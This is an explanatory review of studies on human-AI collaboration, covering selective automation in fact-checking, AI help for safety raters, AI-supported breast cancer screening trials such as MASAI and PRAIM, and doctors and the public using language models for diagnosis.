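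Overlap is the hardest quantity to estimate. Amin and colleagues argue that it should stay about the same as AI improves, because an AI that draws more evidence at random from the same sources picks up familiar and unfamiliar facts in the same proportion as before. In ChatBench, the researchers' preferred method gives an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, which suggests that the better model brought more new information. Their other method reverses the order, giving 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. Overlap also seems to depend on the subject, since the preferred method gives about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

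The data also don't settle how much the workers neglected the correlation. On a scale where 0 is complete neglect and 1 is full awareness, one method puts them at about 0.3 and the other at 1. Both methods reject complete neglect, which Kong and colleagues assumed when they derived their boundaries. If the workers and the AI shared as little evidence as the preferred method suggests, the workers had little to double-count. Radiologists are a better test because they look at the same X-ray as the AI, and they provide stronger evidence that people neglect the correlation.

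## People checking claims and AI answers with AI help

The radiology researchers calculated how well selective automation would work, but no radiologist in their experiment worked that way. Two of them, Agarwal and Moehring, later joined the economist Alexander Wolitzky to test it on people checking facts (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025; August 2026 version). Results were better when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest than when either decided every case. Also showing people the AI's predictions for their cases added almost nothing.

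### Which statements to leave to the AI

Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after every statement. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

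The method depends on a function called V(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI prediction of *x*. An AI deciding alone would call a statement true if *x* is above one half and false if it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The AI should therefore decide alone whenever

$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

and a person should decide the other cases.

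To estimate V(*x*), the researchers showed the AI's predictions to 1,501 people, who judged 30 statements each. When the prediction was 50%, the AI alone would have been right half the time, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by agreeing with the AI. People and the AI are equally accurate at predictions of 33% and 69%. People should decide the statements in between, which were a little under half of the total.

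Designers can use V(*x*) without knowing why people respond to predictions as they do, but they must assume that accuracy depends only on the probability a person sees. For example, someone who learns that 57% of a batch of statements are true must be as accurate, on average, as someone who sees a separate prediction of 57% for each statement. If the assumption holds, the researchers can forecast the results of untested arrangements.

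### Five arrangements compared

About 2,000 other people then judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table compares their accuracy with what the researchers expected from the first experiment. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Who decides | What people see | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
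| AI when confident, people otherwise | No individual prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | AI's prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three rough predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No individual prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people decided everything, seeing the AI's predictions made them more accurate, but they still scored a point below the AI. Selective automation, which left people only the statements the AI was unsure about, achieved synergy and beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the predictions accounted for 0.2 points of that gain, which could easily be chance. An unsure AI's prediction tells people little about whether a statement is true.

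Selective automation also saved a lot of time. People who judged every statement with the AI's prediction spent about 45 seconds on each. With selective automation, the average fell to 20 seconds when people saw predictions and 16 when they didn't, counting the statements that the AI decided as zero. The version with predictions took longer because it sent people a wider range of statements.

The forecasts were all within 1.6 points of the measured results. The largest error was for people who were given no predictions. They did better than forecast, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them. V(*x*) would be less reliable in tasks where the cases that are easy or hard for people more closely match those that are easy or hard for the AI.

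### Less effort and too much confidence

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the chance at 50%. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that spending less effort clearly weakened people's own evidence only on statements the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true. On those, a person relying on that evidence alone would have been right 2.7 percentage points less often.

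Overconfidence did more harm than giving the AI's predictions the wrong weight. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, even though they had repeated chances to notice such mistakes from outcome feedback. The researchers estimate that people would gain 1.7 points if they stopped overrating their own evidence, but only 0.1 points if they weighted the AI's predictions correctly.

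The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI, but they did not give too much to themselves, as the fact-checkers did. In the same kind of model, the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 0.8 times its proper weight and their own evidence 1.6 times. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from the tasks, which were very different. Correlation neglect was probably a smaller problem for the fact-checkers, because their unaided judgments had little in common with the AI's.

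### The same calculation with a newer AI

V(*x*) describes the people rather than the AI, so the researchers could repeat the calculation for a better model without recruiting new participants. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. It classified 86.4% of the statements correctly.

The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements, but it would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than Sol alone. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range where people have an advantage, so people would beat Sol only narrowly on them. If people saw Sol's predictions and judged every statement themselves, accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three points below Sol's own.

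This forecast assumes that people would respond to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. Even the small remaining gain is doubtful, because some of Sol's apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. The researchers examined 20 of these apparent errors and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

The fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, used a more realistic task and an AI that could search the web. Raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini models. The AI fact-checker assessed each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common result, and its confidence was the share of usable results that matched it.

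The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority verdict on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, 1.6 points more than the AI alone.

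The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. But a range of cutoffs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the advantage did not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

They then tested nine kinds of AI assistance, each with a separate group of raters. An assistant based on this AI would be wrong on about two in five of the 280 difficult sentences. When the verdict was right, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored 84% to 86%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. They did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

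Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy on these sentences. Raters' accuracy rose to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI can apparently find useful evidence even when it draws the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see only the evidence can reach a different one.

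Combining the AI with the majority verdicts of raters who saw this evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, two points more than combining it with those of unaided raters. Practice may explain part of the difference, because people from the earlier experiments could join the group with evidence, while the unaided verdicts came from the first round. In the later round, practiced raters no longer gained from assistance, and combining the AI with unaided verdicts gave 90.3%. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate in that round.

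Another way to keep raters from simply adopting a verdict is to show them arguments for both sides. In the Google DeepMind study this avoided overreliance but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because there was so much text that raters ignored it. Other results are mixed:

- Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers first made people more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.
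- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate significantly improved human judges' accuracy. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser became more confident but no more accurate.

### People judging how AI systems behave

AI developers also use human raters to catch harmful behavior by AI systems. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help with this and related tasks. Sampura Research led the nonprofit-funded project, which included researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The team collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. For some questions, people judged whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Other questions tested reasoning or cultural knowledge.

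Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers used their most common answer. The researchers repeated this with two kinds of AI help. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

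| Assistance | Accuracy on all questions | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Gemini's division into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

"The model" here is the one assisting people, not the AI whose behavior they were judging. The researchers asked Sonnet and Gemini the same questions separately and scored their answers. The advice people saw could differ from those answers, especially on some factual questions, where the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

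Overall accuracy barely changed because AI help made people more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong. People with Gemini's help were about one percentage point more accurate than Gemini alone, a small case of synergy, but they caught far fewer of its errors than unaided people did. Help also reduced accuracy on questions clearly related to safety. Unaided people correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for household robots, while people with Sonnet's help correctly judged 81.2% and those with Gemini's help 84.9%.

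The records do not show that the researchers randomly assigned people to the three conditions, so the groups may have differed. But greater ability in the unaided group would not explain the pattern, because a more able group should also have done better on the questions the models got right, and the unaided group did worse on them.

Neither kind of assistance worked quite as intended. The designers offered several possible answers so that people could spot a better one than the model's top choice. But when Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the parts itself on the cultural questions.

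### When the AI is confident and wrong

Always knowing whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided people would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. On questions held out for testing, the best selective automation rule for choosing between them gained only 0.9 of a possible 12 points over Sonnet alone. Across the 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing that the researchers tried, even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better partner alone.

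Selective automation works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and here it often wasn't. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people got right. A rule based on confidence leaves such cases to the AI. In the two fact-checking studies, which each covered one kind of task, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Shi and colleagues had to make the same rules work for very different questions.

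They had also chosen tasks on which a model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. People without AI help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. That share was 8.9% in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which combining human and AI judgments gained 0.4 points over the AI alone.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

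People who doubt an AI's answer can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know.

The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. According to ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*, some of them asked what things looked like in a film, for example which color a team wore in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which usually got them wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, gives the main results:

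| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 44% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 27% | 9% |
| Confidence | 30% | 76% |

Anyone who followed this AI was bound to do badly, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show whether AI advice is harmful in general. The same willingness to follow a good AI would have raised accuracy. The other two rows are more informative because people nearly stopped admitting ignorance and became much more confident, although the AI had given them no sound reason for either. They said "I don't know" less often whether they had asked for the advice or the researchers had simply displayed it.

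When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for right answers and penalized wrong ones, participants asked the AI for advice less often, followed it less and were more accurate. They also said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

Checking an answer can also increase misplaced confidence. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Rejecting a false claim doesn't necessarily make people warier of its source, either. Jones and colleagues found that people who got no feedback resisted some early claims from the consistently wrong adviser, but on the final question they trusted it as much as other people trusted the accurate one. They may have been sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

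## Breast cancer screening with cases divided between AI and radiologists

Fact-checking became slightly more accurate when AI decided the cases in which it had high confidence and people decided the rest. Breast screening programs have tried related arrangements with hundreds of thousands of women. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Radiologists found 29% more cancers this way than pairs of radiologists working without AI, with 44% fewer readings.

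### Double reading

In some European screening programs, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this double reading works in Germany. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in the study, radiologists recalled about 42 and found cancer in about 6.

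The second radiologist therefore spends nearly all of their time on healthy women. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading doubles the work when many regions are short of breast radiologists. Double reading also misses many cancers. The German program detected only 70% to 72% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

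### The MASAI trial

The MASAI researchers enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

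A radiologist still read every examination, so this was not strictly selective automation. The AI determined how much human attention each woman's images received, and radiologists decided whom to recall.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

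| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so it had very few additional false alarms. The increase in detection was statistically significant (ratio 1.29, 95% CI 1.09 to 1.51), while the increase in recalls was not.

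Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Finding a small cancer early can save a woman's life, but some small cancers would never have harmed her. Detecting those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does only harm. Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade and that the AI group had no more of the lowest grade than the control group, which makes overdiagnosis less of a concern.

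### Fewer missed cancers, or more harmless ones

Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, help to show whether the additional detections mattered. There should be fewer of them if screening catches more of the cancers that would soon have caused symptoms. Gommers and colleagues found 12% fewer in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse than double reading, and it succeeded. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports the result as a reduction.

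Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This increase was significant, but it needs careful interpretation. The researchers divide the cancers detected at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which gives

$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\%$$

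A harmless cancer that only the AI group's radiologists detect raises this figure as much as a dangerous one. If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening round, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had about 11 fewer, and even the favorable end of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 33. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have been found. Finding cancers before that later screening may still be a benefit. Chance may also have put a few more women with cancer in the AI group.

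The interval cancers in the AI group tended to be less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers in that group, compared with 89 in the other, and 38 that were larger than two centimeters or more advanced, compared with 48. They reported these differences descriptively and did not test them. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

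An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Britain's own trial, EDITH, will soon start recruiting, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

### PRAIM and the safety alert

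German researchers tested a different arrangement in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI system, Vara MG, tagged 57% of examinations as normal with high confidence. For the 1.5% it rated highly suspicious, it provided a "safety net". Radiologists first read these examinations without help. If a radiologist judged one unsuspicious, the program showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to review it. The system showed no assessment for the remaining examinations, about two in five.

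This design came from a simulation in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used past examinations from the German screening program to calculate what would have happened if the AI had decided the cases it was confident about and a radiologist had decided the rest. The results below come from two screening sites whose images the researchers had not used to develop the AI.

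| | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Cases divided between them | 89.8% | 94.4% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and a radiologist gave better results on both measures than either achieved alone, although the AI was weaker than the radiologist. This is synergy, but it was shown only in a simulation and against a single radiologist, not a pair. Double reading had also found all the cancers in the data, so the AI could get no credit for finding one that both radiologists had missed. A year later, researchers at Google published CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to a clinician.

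In PRAIM, radiologists made the final decision on every examination. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The adjustment matters a lot because the women were not randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported software, and an examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged normal on their list, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as needing a zoom function, which the AI software lacked at first. Their switching moved suspicious examinations, and therefore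 cancers, into the group without AI.

The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of only about 8%. Unadjusted recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists had read an examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. To check for remaining bias, they also ran a placebo analysis in which the AI should have had no apparent effect. The estimate was close to zero, at 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias half as large as the main result. The benefit is probably real, because the habit they discovered would make the AI look worse and MASAI found a similar benefit with random assignment, but its size is less certain. The research team included staff of Vara, which sells the system.

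### Why dividing the cases can help

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists saw the AI's prediction for every patient, and uncertain predictions made their readings worse. PRAIM's radiologists saw the AI's opinion only when it was confident. The safety net alert appeared only after they had formed their own view, and on fewer than 1 in 100 examinations. They didn't have to weigh an uncertain AI estimate, such as 30%, against their own mild suspicion about an image.

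Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, just under half. Leibig and colleagues had assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every alert. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of all the cancers in that group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

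Dividing cases also shifts radiologists' attention to the images that need it. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on one without a tag and 99 seconds on one with a safety alert. They found 20 cancers in the 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or about 1 in 7,700, compared with about 1 in 64 in the rest of the AI group. Radiologists may also be more accurate when reading a set of examinations in which cancer is more common, since inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

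Letting radiologists overrule the AI's normal tags also led to many unnecessary recalls, because the tags were nearly always right. Radiologists overruled the tag and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancers the AI had missed and 1,885 were healthy. Leaving aside the radiologists' reading time, this was worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would say it is, since a recall usually means some anxious days and a missed cancer can be fatal.

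Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, almost the same increase as before, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. As in the chest X-ray calculation, they might read the remaining examinations differently if they knew the easy ones were gone.

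None of this proves that dividing the cases caused the gains, because MASAI changed the number of readers and also gave radiologists risk scores and marks on the images. In *AuntMinnie's AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says the team is still studying how the AI affects radiologists' reading of low-risk and high-risk cases. A study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each examination, is some evidence against crediting the division of cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that radiologists there found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, with no significant change in recalls, although the AI took over none of their cases. AI advice can evidently help in mammography without a division of cases, perhaps because the AI is good at finding small spots that people overlook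 and a radiologist can check a marked spot quickly.

### How well the AI reads alone

MASAI and PRAIM compare whole screening arrangements, and neither has an AI-alone arm, so they show augmentation but cannot show synergy.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to answering this. Its researchers applied several arrangements to the same women and compared each with double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% CI 1.00 to 1.09), and that the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The radiologist seems to have added about 6% to what the AI found. That would fit synergy, but the margin over two radiologists is small, and a full comparison must also count the healthy women whom each arrangement recalled. Even the AI-alone result involved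 people, because examinations that the AI flagged went to a consensus conference.

A more recent Spanish trial of 31,301 women gave the AI a larger role. The AI cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Every examination was also double-read in the ordinary way, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, according to the abstract on cancer.fr. AuntMinnie reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is roughly seven additional recalls for each additional cancer, a much worse ratio than in MASAI, where it was close to one to one.

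Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian simulation by Moshina and colleagues with results in the same direction. If the AI had read 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms first and passed only the high-risk ones to a radiologist, human readings would have fallen by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed.

AI may also now outperform the individual radiologist. In Leibig and colleagues' data it was slightly worse, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that a Google system caught more cancers than the first radiologist, 54.1% against 43.7%, on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. (Both figures are low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months.) The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, and the radiologist 95.2%. The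 researchers then ran the AI on new examinations at 12 sites, without letting it influence anyone's care, and had to reset its threshold for flagging an examination because the images differed from the earlier ones. A screening program that lets an AI clear examinations alone would have to monitor for such shifts, since no radiologist would look at the images it cleared.

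## Doctors and patients using language models

A language model can discuss a whole case, whereas a mammography program attaches a score or a mark to an image. A doctor or patient using a language model therefore has to decide what to tell it, what to ask and how much of the reply to believe. In the first randomized trial with American doctors, in late 2023, access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. Later trials found clearer gains for doctors who used a model, but these doctors still didn't outperform the model alone.

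### The first trial with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 fully trained physicians and 24 residents. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases described real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

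For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the full cases with a prompt they had refined beforehand, and the same graders scored its answers.

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% CI −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than doctors without it after statistical adjustment (95% CI 2 to 30). This interval is wide partly because GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each.

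These scores mostly measure how well someone sets out the evidence. Of the 19 points for each case, 12 were given for findings that supported or opposed the three diagnoses and 2 for the final diagnosis. That favors a model that can write long, complete lists in seconds over a doctor who has about nine minutes per case. The odds of getting the final diagnosis at least partly right were 1.9 times as high for doctors with GPT-4 as for doctors without it (95% CI 0.9 to 4.0). The difference could be due to chance, but the trial doesn't rule out a sizable benefit on the final diagnosis.

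Goh and colleagues suggest that poor prompting held the doctors back. The researchers gave GPT-4 every detail of the case, while the doctors had no training in using the model, and 28% of them had used it once or never. A doctor who asks what causes fever and a rash will get a generic list, because the question leaves out the patient's travels and blood tests. If doctors ask only about the disease they already suspect, they will mostly read about that disease.

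Another possible cause is anchoring, which means sticking too closely to one's first idea. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia may read the remaining evidence as support for that diagnosis and dismiss the model's suggestion of a blood clot in the lung. Better prompts would not help this doctor, because the model has already given the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

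Doctors did benefit from the same model on a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage a patient, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only the usual references.

### Having the doctor or the AI answer first

Some of the same researchers then changed how doctors and the model worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors the same six cases and scored their answers the same way. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into a customized GPT-4, which should have removed much of the prompting problem.

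One group of doctors consulted the AI from the start. The other group wrote down their own answers first, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI was supposed to analyze the case independently, then show where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticize both views. The doctor could then revise their answers.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a similar sequence with GPT-5 and 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Doctors in the AI group gave their diagnoses, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise them. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

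The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between doctors alone and the AI alone closed when doctors used the AI. At 100%, doctors using the AI would match the AI alone, and above 100% they would achieve synergy.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
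| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The improvement since the first trial is large, but the new workflow may not be the only reason for it. The doctors in the second trial had more experience with AI, and the trial had no separate group working without it. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, and some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again.

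The two opinions were not fully independent either. Everett and colleagues told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers until it had finished its own analysis, but they sent the instruction and the answers in the same message. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor who treats this agreement as independent confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice. Designers could prevent this by having the AI answer before it receives the doctor's opinion.

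In the kidney trial, the doctors' main problem was relying too little on GPT-5. When their first answer was wrong and its suggestion was right, they corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 cases. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Doctors who have committed to a diagnosis seem to rarely adopt the AI's errors, but they also miss about half of its useful corrections.

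Committing to an answer first may have another drawback. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group that never got one. Perhaps they tried less hard because they knew help was coming, though differences between the groups could also explain the gap. The fair measure of the benefit is therefore the 20-point difference between the groups, not the 32-point rise within the AI group.

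*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies covering all kinds of medical AI, also found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgment first. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between doctors who used the AI from the start and doctors who answered first, but those who used it from the start did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. So the evidence doesn't favor making doctors answer first, at least when the AI is much more accurate than they are. The order matters more if the AI's rare errors are dangerous.

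Training may help doctors accept more of the AI's good advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and others in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course on using AI before the test. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. But that comparison can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the model.

None of these results shows synergy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* does not show it either. Doctors with AI and the AI alone did not differ significantly, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. The medical trials fit the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found for generative AI in general.

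### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people in Britain, most of whom, unlike doctors, did not know which details of a case matter. Participants read about a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and imagined themselves in that position. They then chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

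The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
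| Model talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People with a language model were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The models did not provide even augmentation on this measure.

Much of the loss occurred because people did not tell the model enough. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in just seven of those. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

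More information was lost when the model replied. The model mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. In the end, participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

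The gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller for the decision about what to do, which matters more to a patient than the name of the disease. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, while people using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models were wrong often enough that many people would have received the wrong advice even if they and the model had communicated perfectly.

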